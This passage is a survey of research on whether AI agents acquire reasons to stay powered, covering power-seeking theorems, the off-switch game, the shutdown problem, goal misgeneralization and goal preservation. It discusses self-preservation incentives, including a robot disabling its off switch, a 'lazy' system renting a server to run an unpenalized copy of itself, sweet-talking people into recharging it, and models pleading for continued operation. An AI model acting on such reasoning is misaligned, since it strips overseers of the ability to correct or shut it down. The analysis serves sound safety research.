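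*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) extends rewards of this kind to agents with partners. It stresses that such agents have "vulnerable" bodies, meaning that it gets harder for them to look after themselves as their condition worsens. For example, a robot whose motors weaken as its battery drains has to set off for the charger earlier than its remaining charge alone would suggest.

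A drive can also influence a system without sending it to a charger. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), each agent computes a signal *M* that adjusts how it learns and makes decisions:

*M* = *ξ*₁(1 − *b*) + *ξ*₂*τ*

Here *b* is the battery level as a fraction of its maximum, *τ* is the fraction of mission time elapsed, and *ξ*₁ and *ξ*₂ are weights. If both weights are 0.5, an agent with 30 percent charge and 80 percent of its time gone has a signal of 0.35 + 0.4 = 0.75. The signal doesn't distinguish between the two shortages, because it is 0.5 both for an empty battery at the start of a mission and for a full battery at the end. The first agent needs to charge and the second needs to hurry, so some other part of the agent has to tell these cases apart.

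*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an experiment without any reward for energy. Its agents would use energy with every action and regain it by catching prey, but they would be rewarded only for general motives such as curiosity, not for the catch itself. The experiment would test whether such agents still keep their energy steady. Because an agent might follow prey for reasons unrelated to energy, the experiment would also record how low an agent's energy was when it began to pursue prey steadily.

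### Hunger in LeCun's design

LeCun had argued on Facebook that hard-wired objectives are stronger than subgoals, and his 2022 paper includes a hard-wired objective for the agent's power supply. The paper describes a possible design, not a working system. The proposed agent tries to keep a measure of its discomfort low. LeCun calls this measure "energy", but it has nothing to do with electricity, so "cost" is a clearer word here.

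Part of the cost comes from a module called the intrinsic cost, which the agent can't change by learning. LeCun suggests that a robot's module should include equivalents of pain, hunger and instinctive fear, and he lists "low levels of energy reserves in the power source" among the things it could measure. The module adds up several terms:

*IC*(*s*) = *u*₁*IC*₁(*s*) + *u*₂*IC*₂(*s*) + …

Here *s* is the state of the world, each *IC*ᵢ is a separate drive and each *u*ᵢ is its weight. Another module, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. To plan, the agent uses its world model to predict the results of different actions, then chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost.

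In this design, a hungry robot chooses its response by predicting what would work. It could drive to its dock, look for another socket or ask somebody for help. LeCun argues that giving an agent an objective is more robust than programming a behaviour, because unexpected conditions can make the behaviour useless. For example, if someone moves the dock, a robot with a fixed route will drive to the old place, whereas a planner that notices the change can go to the new one.

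LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent doesn't drift into bad behaviour, but another module, the configurator, can change the weights of its terms to suit the task. Suppose that the battery's cost runs from 0 when it is full to 1 when it is empty, that missing coffee also has a cost of 1, and that fetching coffee uses 30 percent of the charge. If the robot compares only the situations before and after the errand, then with equal weights the coffee removes a cost of 1 and the lost charge adds 0.3. If the battery's weight is four times the coffee's, the lost charge counts for 1.2 and the robot stays at home. If the configurator sets the battery's weight to zero, the battery's cost has no effect, and the robot will protect its charge only if it works out that it needs the charge to deliver the coffee.

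A drive to save energy would affect a robot differently from hunger. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives "not wasting energy" as an example of an intrinsic cost. A robot with a low battery can reduce its hunger by driving to the charger, but it can most surely save energy by standing still.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steve Byrnes argues that hunger would be dangerous in a capable planner. If the system expected that people might not recharge it, it would have a reason to sweet-talk them or, more effectively, to get into a position where it didn't need their permission. Byrnes doubts that removing the hunger term would solve the problem, since many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give a system reasons to keep running.

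Even so, removing the hunger term would make a difference, because a system that wants power only to finish one solar cell design has no use for it once the design is done.

### Which of these drives are values?

EcoBot-II doesn't value charge in Heylighen's sense, because its circuit only determines when to release energy and doesn't rank any options. The tortoises are a less clear case. Low charge changes where a tortoise goes, but the circuit never compares charging with anything else the tortoise could do. Newspapers said the tortoises had a sense of hunger, which describes their behavior better than it describes how they worked.

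The 20 percent rule ranks charging above delivering coffee when the battery is low. This is an odd sort of value, though, because no amount of coffee can outweigh charging at 19 percent, and charging counts for nothing at 21 percent. Lewis and Cañamero's robot more plausibly values energy, since it compares how hungry it is with how thirsty it is, and a change in either can alter its choice. But it can't plan for future hunger, for example by storing food.

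A robot that learns from Keramati and Gutkin's reward can find new ways to keep its battery near the set point. LeCun's proposed agent could also plan ahead to do this. Both would value charge in the ordinary sense, and for its own sake, because their objectives include it separately from any task.

The designer usually wants the battery charged only so that the robot can do its job. Charge is therefore an instrumental value for the designer, even when it is a final value for the robot.

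## How many goals make staying powered worthwhile

A robot with no built-in drive to recharge will look after its battery only if its goal gives it a reason to. A robot working alone to fetch coffee has such a reason, because the coffee won't arrive if its battery dies, but a robot with a loud fan and the goal of keeping an office silent has a reason to shut itself off. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that a wide range of goals give a system a reason to stay powered, and several researchers have tried to prove this or to work out how wide the range is. Their answers depend heavily on how they count goals and on what they assume the system can do while it is on.

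### Taking energy from places that don't matter

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) describe an agent in a universe made up of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Actions can use up or produce resources. The agent scores each region's final state and follows a plan with the highest possible total score.

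An agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent can collect resources in such a region without any lasting loss, and without diverting resources that its plan needs elsewhere, at least one of its best plans collects them. If those resources would also let it score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes some.

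Their "Bit Universe" shows how this works. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy any bit by burning it, which yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it cares about one region, which contains three 0s, and is indifferent to another region with three bits. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn one 0 in the first region to change another, so it ends up with a single 1. If it burns the second region, it has enough energy to turn all three 0s into 1s.

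An agent that cares only a little about the second region may still take energy from it. Burning that region gains the agent 2 points, so if nothing that happens there can change the agent's score by more than 1.5, the agent will still take some of the region's energy. Similarly, a coffee robot that cares only slightly about the plants in the next office may unplug their lamp to use the socket.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful system with no preferences about people would leave them alone only if the resources around them were not worth taking. They consider this implausible because each square metre of land receives nearly 3 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a day.

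But the agent in the Bit Universe has a reason to collect energy only while it can use it. If its own region contained two 0s instead of three, burning a third bit would neither help nor hurt it. The theorems also don't show how many goals give an agent a reason to collect resources. They show what follows if the resources are easy enough to acquire and useful enough.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems support the value of gathering energy better than the value of staying on. In their model, the agent is outside its universe and can always act, even with no resources. They say they could represent its death by removing every action that has an effect, but they call such solutions "somewhat ad hoc". Their conclusion that powerful systems are likely to have incentives to preserve themselves therefore goes further than their theorems.

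### Three times in four

One way to estimate how many goals favour staying on is to list the possible outcomes and assign values to them at random. Suppose a robot will end up forever in one of four states: switched off, or running in the kitchen, the lobby or the hall. Someone shuffles four slips of paper with different numbers on them and gives one to each state as its value. The robot then goes to the state with the highest number.

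There are 24 ways to deal out the slips. The off state gets the highest number in 6 of them, and one of the three rooms gets it in the other 18. The robot therefore stays on in three quarters of them, although nobody gave it a preference for running. With 999,999 rooms, it would switch itself off in only one case in a million.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applies this kind of counting to Markov decision processes. The proof swaps values between states. If the off state has the highest value, exchanging its value with the kitchen's gives an arrangement for which the robot should stay on. Every arrangement that favours being off therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so at least half of the arrangements favour staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the figure to at least three-quarters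 for a small example from the earlier paper.

Turner and colleagues define "power" as the ability to achieve many different goals, called "influence" here to avoid confusion with electricity. They measure a state's influence by averaging the best result the agent can get from that state over many possible goals. If the values in the robot example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being off is worth 0.5 on average. Being on with a free choice of rooms is worth 0.75, because the robot gets the best of three draws.

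The three-in-four result needs several assumptions:

- Every state has the same chance of getting any given value.
- The robot knows how its world works and always chooses the best plan.
- It can reach any of the rooms and stay there, at no cost or risk.
- It cares only about where it ends up, however long it takes to get there.
- Being off is a single state that it can never leave.

An impatient robot might violate the fourth assumption because it might settle for a fairly good state nearby. Turner and colleagues also have a result for agents that discount later rewards, but it applies only if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, with the same timing.

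The last assumption matters a great deal for electricity. Turner and colleagues' theorem for patient agents concerns where an agent stays in the long run, and the agent can pass through any state it can leave again. If an office worker switches the robot back on every morning, being off is no longer permanent, and the theorem doesn't imply that the robot has a reason to avoid it.

Turner and colleagues also apply their result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They ignore the game's usual score and consider arbitrary ways of rewarding its states. Most of these make it best not to die immediately, because a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other final states. But in their version, each "game over" screen shows how the maze looked when the player died. Some of those final states are therefore later deaths, and an agent may stay alive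 now because it prefers to die somewhere else.

### Choice and chance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow also assigns desires at random but finds no better than even odds that an agent will favor survival. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires give a number to every way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent of one another and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given amount above that value as below it. Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

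Suppose the robot can't steer, so if it stays on, it ends up in one of the three rooms by chance. Staying on is then worth the average of three random numbers, while being off is worth one random number. The average is equally likely to be higher or lower than the single number, so the robot chooses to stay on only half the time. In Turner and colleagues' version, the figure rises to three in four because the robot can pick the best of the three rooms.

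Gallow's theorem still holds when the robot can steer, but it compares only two complete plans at a time. "Go to the kitchen", "go to the lobby" and "go to the hall" each beat "switch off" half the time. But the robot switches off only if being off beats all three rooms, which happens a quarter of the time. Both results are correct, and the second is more useful for predicting whether the robot will stay on.

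Gallow accepts that agents with random desires tend to prefer acts that leave them more choices later. Suppose such an agent sees one of five prizes each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. It will wait on the first day four times in five, because the first prize is the one it wants most only one time in five.

Keeping more choices open can be dangerous. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can end the game alive or play a round of Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan ends the game immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so she will probably play. She is most likely to play if she chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it.

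This example shows that a preference for options can lead an agent to risk its life, but the agent has strange desires. It treats being alive after two rounds and being alive after three as separate outcomes with unrelated values. A coffee robot would value the two equally, so it would have no reason to play.

Gallow's general assumption that values are independent is open to the same objection, since a system that values coffee on Monday will probably value it on Tuesday. Gallow has replied that critics of this way of assigning probabilities to desires should propose an alternative. That is a fair request, because the claim that "most" goals favour survival has no clear meaning without some way to weight them.

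Gallow also objects that the earlier models include preferences about the results of an act but not about the act itself. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might dislike interrupting its work to collect resources, even if the resources would help later. Similarly, a robot that dislikes the trip to its charger might not go, even when more charge would improve its chances of achieving its goal.

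### Doing nothing with the power on

Tarsney offers an argument for survival that doesn't require counting rooms. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing, which Tarsney suggests would lead to roughly the same results as being destroyed. Survival therefore keeps open the outcomes that destruction would have brought about, and it usually adds others.

An agent with a random goal is then at least as likely to choose survival as destruction. If survival adds any possibility, the agent is more likely to choose it than not. If survival lets the agent shift the chances of all the outcomes in any direction, almost every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, even at a small risk.

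Tarsney says that the argument involves some idealisation. It can fail for a robot, for example, because a robot that idles with its power on still uses electricity and makes fan noise. If its goal is a silent office, idling doesn't give the same result as being off. If the robot can switch itself off at any time, staying on for another minute sets that goal back only slightly, but the extra noise still counts against it.

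Real choices also tend to open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no measure of influence can predict what an agent will choose under every kind of random goal. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two devices. The first lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each.

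An agent that is content with all but one of the four outcomes should take the first device, because it is then certain to succeed, while the second device would give it a five in six chance. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes should take the second device, because that raises its chance of success from a third to a half. So even agents that all want more influence may want different resources. For example, one robot might do best with a spare battery and another with a faster motor.

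According to Tarsney, predictions about whether an agent will seek influence are more reliable when the agent has a good chance of getting nearly unlimited influence, which would help with almost any goal. They are less reliable when there are many strong competitors, because seeking influence is then risky.

### From random goals to the goals people choose

Thorstad finds the strong form of instrumental convergence unproven. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain means so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. That doesn't follow from the means being useful. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of a person's goals, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people's welfare.

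Turner and colleagues represent being off as a single state. One of Thorstad's objections is that designers could replace that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same method of counting implies that most agents will tend to go there, and designers could fill it with harmless activities such as counting sheep. One might reply that a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, but then we can't infer much about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the argument that agents will avoid being off relies on the same inference.

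Dreamland is a better answer to the danger than to the need for electricity, since an agent in Dreamland still has to be running. But a similar change can remove the robot's reason to stay on. If being switched off in the kitchen, in the lobby and in the hall count as three separate states, there are three ways to be off and three ways to be on, so the odds that a goal favors staying on are even. The odds are also even with only one off state if the robot values all three rooms equally. The figure of three in four therefore depends partly on how someone chose to describe the building.

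Thorstad also questions how much we can learn about any particular agent from the rearranged values. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could, mathematically, have had the opposite values, but it doesn't follow that this could easily have happened. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, whereas the practical question is what will happen given the designers' choices.

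Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good objective and that some arrangements of values may be more likely than others, but they argue that it may still be hard to find an objective that doesn't encourage harmful behaviour. Tarsney adds that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) likewise says that the critics' arguments "do not dissolve the safety concern" but change what the evidence has to show.

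A robot that meets the conditions for a derived value still has a reason to charge its battery. But Thorstad's criticism undermines any attempt to say what percentage of goals provide that reason, because people don't choose robots' goals at random. The kinds of jobs people give robots are a better guide to how common that reason is.

### Goals that give no reason to get more power

A system that can finish its job on its present charge has no reason to get more, as in the example of the café in the lobby. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this agent because it would only delay the delivery.

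LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the goal of using as few resources as possible. A robot that wants to minimise its own use of electricity should switch itself off at once. But if the goal is for the whole building to use as little electricity as possible, the robot may do better to stay on and turn off the lights, provided that this saves more than the robot uses.

The same page describes two AI systems with the same goal, where the weaker one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take over. This makes sense if the weaker system uses something the stronger one needs. Suppose two coffee robots share one charger. The faster robot delivers 95 percent of its orders when it has the charger to itself, but only 80 percent when it shares. If the slower robot would deliver only half of the orders the faster one misses, the two together fill 90 percent. The slower robot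 can therefore get more coffee delivered by switching itself off.

These exceptions are easy to describe, but that doesn't make them common. A company that buys a delivery robot will probably want it to work every day for years, and such a broad goal gives the robot a reason to recharge unless somebody else charges it. Short tasks are common too, especially for software that answers one question at a time.

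### The lazy agent

Some goals seem limited but leave room for endless checking. A robot whose goal is to deliver one cup of coffee could keep checking because it is only 99 percent sure it has delivered it. A system whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips in a bin could likewise stay on forever to recount them and guard the bin, or even build a fortress around it.

One way to prevent this is to penalize the system slightly for every thought and action. Suppose that having the right number of paperclips is worth 1, and that the system estimates a 99.9 percent chance of success if it stops now. More work can then gain it at most 0.001, so it won't build a fortress if the effort carries a penalty of 0.01.

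The usual reply is that a lazy system could get another system to do the work. It might rent a server and install a copy of its own program without the part that penalizes effort. If the penalty for doing this is only 0.0001, it's worthwhile, because the copy will guard the bin tirelessly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same worry about Herbert Simon's "satisficing" agent, a related design that accepts any plan that is good enough. Building a powerful agent to pursue the goal would easily qualify as such a plan.

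The reply works better against the satisficing agent, whose design does nothing to discourage making a helper. A lazy system, by contrast, makes one only if the expected gain outweighs the effort. If it were already 99.9999 percent sure of its paperclips, a helper could raise that probability by at most 0.000001, which wouldn't justify even the effort of renting the server. Its designers could also count a copy's effort as the system's own, though they would then have to define a copy and deal with other kinds of help, such as paying a person to guard the bin.

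If the lazy system does make a tireless copy, the original no longer has much reason to stay on, but the copy does, because it will keep guarding the bin as long as there is any chance of losing a paperclip.

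## How values about staying powered stand to higher values

A robot that charges its battery so that it can deliver coffee values charge as a means to that end. Valuing charge and valuing coffee delivery usually favour the same actions. But some goals are better served by switching the robot off, and a robot that has learned to seek charge as a means may keep seeking it when it no longer helps.

### Charging for the sake of something else

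The coffee robot's reason to charge comes from its goal, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that such a reason doesn't depend on what most agents or most goals have in common. The reason's strength depends on how much the coffee is worth. Charging first raised the chance of success by 0.35, so it is worth 0.35 if a cup is worth 1 and 0.70 if a cup is worth 2. Once the coffee is on the desk, charging for that errand is worth nothing, as LeCun pointed out.

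A robot may also have other goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that self-preservation can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together. Suppose a night-shift worker is asleep beside the charger, and the robot counts waking the worker as a loss of 0.5. Charging now would gain 0.35 but wake the worker, for a net loss of 0.15, so the robot should set out on a low battery.

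The robot has to weigh these goals together. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains that combining the best behaviour for each goal can produce bad behaviour overall. The best plan for coffee is to drive to the charger, and the best plan for the sleeper is to stand still. A robot that switched between the two plans might stop halfway to the charger, having used some of its charge without making the coffee.

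### When a higher value calls for switching off

People sometimes put other goals ahead of staying alive. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* suggests that they do this partly because they can think further ahead than they will live. A fish looks only a short way into the future and can usually survive that long. People know they can't survive forever, and they can care about what happens after they die.

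A robot can put a goal ahead of staying on without any such knowledge, as the robot with the loud fan does when it switches itself off to keep an office silent. The choice is harder for a robot meant to do what is best for its owner, because it may not know whether the owner would be better off if it stayed on.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this choice. In the game, a robot is considering an action but is unsure how good it would be for a human. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off.

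Suppose the coffee robot is considering throwing away some papers to make room for a cup. The papers have a 0.6 chance of being rubbish, in which case throwing them away is worth +10 to the owner, and a 0.4 chance of being needed, in which case it is worth −10. Being off is worth 0. The owner knows which papers matter.

| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (0.6) | Owner needs the papers (0.4) | Expected value |
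|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the owner | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 6 because the owner lets the robot go ahead only when the papers are rubbish. Disabling the off switch would lower the expected value by 4 because the robot would lose the benefit of what the owner knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

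A person can switch a robot off because its plan is bad. Lightning or a flat battery would stop the robot whether its plan was good or bad, so neither prevents bad actions in particular. Suppose waiting for the owner is worth 6 to a robot with a charged battery. If a worn battery has a 0.4 chance of dying before the robot can do anything, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. Charging restores the value to 6, so charging is worth 2.4. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its battery charged and also a reason to leave its off switch working.

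The result assumes that the robot aims at the human's good, that waiting has no downside, that the robot makes only one decision, and that the human knows how good the action would be and chooses accordingly. The first assumption is false for a robot whose utility function includes only coffee.

People make mistakes, however. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether or not the papers matter, waiting is worth

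0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than the 2 from acting at once when *e* is below 0.4, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should wait if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They also say a robot should not always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch, because a toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong with the driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot should do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. It calls the original assumptions about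 both "typically not realistic".

The main objection is that a robot that is sure of its values gains nothing by deferring. If the coffee robot is certain that clearing the papers is worth +10, it gets 10 by acting or by waiting for an owner who never makes mistakes, but only 9.9 on average by waiting for one who is wrong 1 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves prove that a robot with no doubt about the human's preferences should wait only if the human is perfectly rational.

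A robot that spent years learning what its owner wanted would therefore have less and less reason to leave its off switch alone. At 99 percent confidence, it should defer only to an owner who is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly answer this in a footnote. Even a robot that knows exactly what its owner wants may lack some fact the owner has. It might know that the owner likes a clear desk but not that the top sheet is a contract due tonight.

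That answer helps only if the robot accepts that it may be missing something. An owner most needs to be able to switch off a robot that is wrongly certain of both the facts and the owner's wishes, but in the game, that robot has no reason to allow it.

Designers could try to keep the robot permanently unsure, but a robot that can't tell good actions from bad ones won't know what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could disable the switch, read the papers itself and then decide, it could get the full 6 without relying on an owner who might make a mistake.

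In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. In reply, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog wants to eat it, but prefers to drop it when his owner tells him to. Similarly, an AI system could prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when someone asks.

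A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong. If the request raised the robot's estimate of the chance that the papers matter from 0.4 to 0.8, the expected value of acting would be 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, and the robot should switch itself off. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects agents to resist such requests has to explain why the agents would care so little about what people want. That is reasonable, but a prediction that agents will comply also needs an explanation of how designers will make them care.

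### When the means becomes an end

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill used money to show how people can come to value a means for its own sake. At first, people want money only for what it will buy. Some later want to have it more than they want to spend it, and a miser is the extreme case. The philosopher Nick Land goes further and claims that all ends began as means.

Valuing a means for its own sake can be useful because it saves time. A parent who loves a crying baby gets up at night without first working out how this will help the child grow up. This benefit is smaller for a system with plenty of computing time, which can work out the value of staying charged whenever it matters.

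Designers can accidentally make charge an end in itself by rewarding it directly. For example, they might give a robot a bonus of 0.01 for each minute on its dock, to help it learn where the charger is. Two hours on the dock would then earn 1.2, more than the 1 it gets for a cup of coffee. If nothing limits the bonus, the robot may learn to stay on the dock.

Training can have the same effect even if the reward is only for coffee. If every training run requires the robot to charge before it delivers, a robot that values charge and one that values only coffee may behave the same way. They will differ only when charging stops helping, which may not happen until after training.

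Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar modelled this kind of uncertainty in 2023. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best behaviour in training. In a new situation with one way to be off and many ways to stay on, most of these functions favour staying on. Thorstad objects that training shapes behaviour in new situations more than this model assumes. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one.

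Trained systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for opening chests in a maze and needed a key for each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

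The agent was a small program that had only played in mazes, but it treated keys much as a miser treats money. Its behaviour shows that an agent can learn to pursue a means beyond the point where it helps, even when only the end is rewarded.

The more recent evidence about systems that value their own running is less direct. The language models in *Shared SFT Lessons* learned to plead for their continued operation from examples written to teach that, so they don't show a means turning into an end. In experiments published in 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button made the run longer. Agents trained in the standard way often learned to press the button, but the extra coins they could collect in a longer run are enough to explain this. Shutdown tests on language models are similarly hard to interpret, since a model that avoids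 shutdown may only be trying to finish its task.

### Whether a system has a reason to keep its goal

If the coffee robot could foresee that more training would turn it into a miser, it would predict fewer cups of coffee, so many writers conclude that it would try to prevent the change. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the usual argument that an agent which cares only about maximising a utility function will never take an action it predicts will alter that function.

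Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Arguments for instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality. Southan and colleagues claim that an agent can abandon its goal without violating means-rationality, because it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

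In an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal by the second. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she stops. In their view, she did what her goal required while she had it, and after that it was no longer her goal.

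They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. Suppose the coffee robot wants to deliver coffee on Tuesday. On their view, it would be irrational for the robot to drain its battery on Monday night, but not irrational for it to delete its goal. The robot therefore has a reason to stay powered for as long as it wants to deliver coffee, but means-rationality does not require it to keep wanting this.

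This is odd, because draining the battery and deleting the goal both leave the desk without coffee on Tuesday, and the robot can predict this on Monday. In a discussion of *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and keeping her goal is a necessary means to getting one. The critic added that an agent is irrational if it fails to take the necessary means, whether or not it still has the goal when the failure happens.

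Other critics said that the argument works only for myopic agents, which look no further than their next step. Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on myopia, because an agent could foresee having no coffee on Tuesday and still treat that as irrelevant if it would no longer want any by then. The critics' objection seems stronger if they ask which goal the agent uses to judge the future.

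Suppose the robot expects to deliver a cup of coffee with probability 0.95 on each of five days. After Monday's delivery, it could replace its goal with one that is certain to succeed, such as leaving its dock where it is. If the robot judges the whole week by its present goal, it should keep that goal, because keeping it is worth 4.75 cups and replacing it is worth only 0.95. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, it should replace the goal, because doing so is worth 0.95 + 4 = 4.95, compared with 4.75 for keeping it.

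The simple decision system from Yudkowsky's penicillin example works in the first way, because it scores every outcome with one utility function. A robot built this way will protect its goal if it understands that the goal affects its later actions. Southan and colleagues may still be right that rationality doesn't require anyone to build such robots.

Even a robot that judges everything by its present goal can accept a change to that goal if the change makes no difference to what it does. If its office has only white mugs, for example, the robot loses nothing by changing its goal from "deliver coffee" to "deliver coffee in a white mug", as long as nobody buys other mugs.

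Another reader of the paper thought that Southan had separated goals from desires. If someone tells their boss that finishing a report is their goal but has no desire to finish it, most people would doubt that it is a goal. Southan agreed that this point needed more work. Gallow also provides some evidence on the other side, finding that agents with randomly chosen desires still have a bias towards preserving them.

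Southan's claim is modest. In the same discussion, Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and said that the paper doesn't predict what AI systems will do. One commenter argued that developers will probably build systems that protect their goals anyway, because people roughly do this themselves and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible but replied that it concerns the systems people are likely to build, whereas instrumental convergence is supposed to apply to any rational agent.

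### An argument from Aristotle

Fourie (2025) argues in *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems* that designers should accept instrumental goals as features of AI systems and manage them, instead of treating them as failures. This would apply to the value a goal can give to staying powered, which designers might otherwise want to remove while keeping the goal. The argument draws on Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak tree grows and feeds itself because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie thinks AI systems, like beds, get their purposes from people.

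The original version described instrumental tendencies as "per se" outcomes, meaning that they follow from what the system is. A revised version, *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, drops this claim because, in Aristotle's strict sense, only natural things have such outcomes. It relies instead on Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Bricks aren't necessary in themselves, but they are necessary if there is to be a house. Similarly, a robot has to get energy if it is to work for a long time where energy is scarce, even if no designer wrote "get energy" into its program.

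Fourie allows that other instrumental goals arise by accident. Aristotle's example of an accident is a man who goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. In an AI system, an unusual user request might combine with a quirk in its training to produce a goal that nobody planned. Fourie concludes that designers can't eliminate instrumental goals as they would a software bug, because some follow from the job itself and nobody can foresee all the accidents.

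Aristotle's principle of hypothetical necessity shows that something has to supply a system's power, but not that the system itself has to pursue it. A house needs bricks, but the builder gets them. A welding arm likewise needs current but has no goal of getting any. A system has to pursue power itself only if it plans ahead and must find its own supply, and designers can often avoid building such a system.

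The point about accidents is also weaker than it looks, because engineers can't foresee every bug in ordinary software either, yet they fix the ones they find.

Fourie proposes shortening how far ahead a system plans, so that it has less need to preserve itself or acquire resources. This is sensible, but it means designers can sometimes remove an instrumental goal by changing the conditions that produce it. If Fourie counts this as managing the goal, then managing a goal differs less from eliminating it than Fourie suggests.

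Cullen and colleagues' coin-collecting agents provide a more direct test. The researchers used a special reward to train them to be neutral about how long a run lasted, choosing short and long runs equally often. The agents also had to collect as many coins as they could in the time they had. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the agents scored close to the maximum on both. So, at least on a small grid, an agent can pursue a goal competently in the time it has without valuing more time.

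But the measure of competence compares an agent only with others whose runs are equally long. If a short run earns 1 coin and a long run earns 10, a neutral agent averages 5.5 coins, while an agent that always presses the button gets 10. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit, because a long run could be worth any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

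This supports a weaker version of Fourie's claim. Designers can remove a system's reason to keep itself running, but the system will then do worse at any job that depends on it keeping itself running. If neutrality led the coffee robot to charge before only half of its errands, its average chance of success would fall from 0.95 to 0.775. An office worker could restore it to 0.95 by plugging the robot in.

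## What language-model agents do when their running is at stake

A language model's program contains no list of goals that researchers could read, so its values are hard to find out. Researchers therefore put language-model agents in situations where the agents might stop running, and record what they do.

### An energy store and no stated goal

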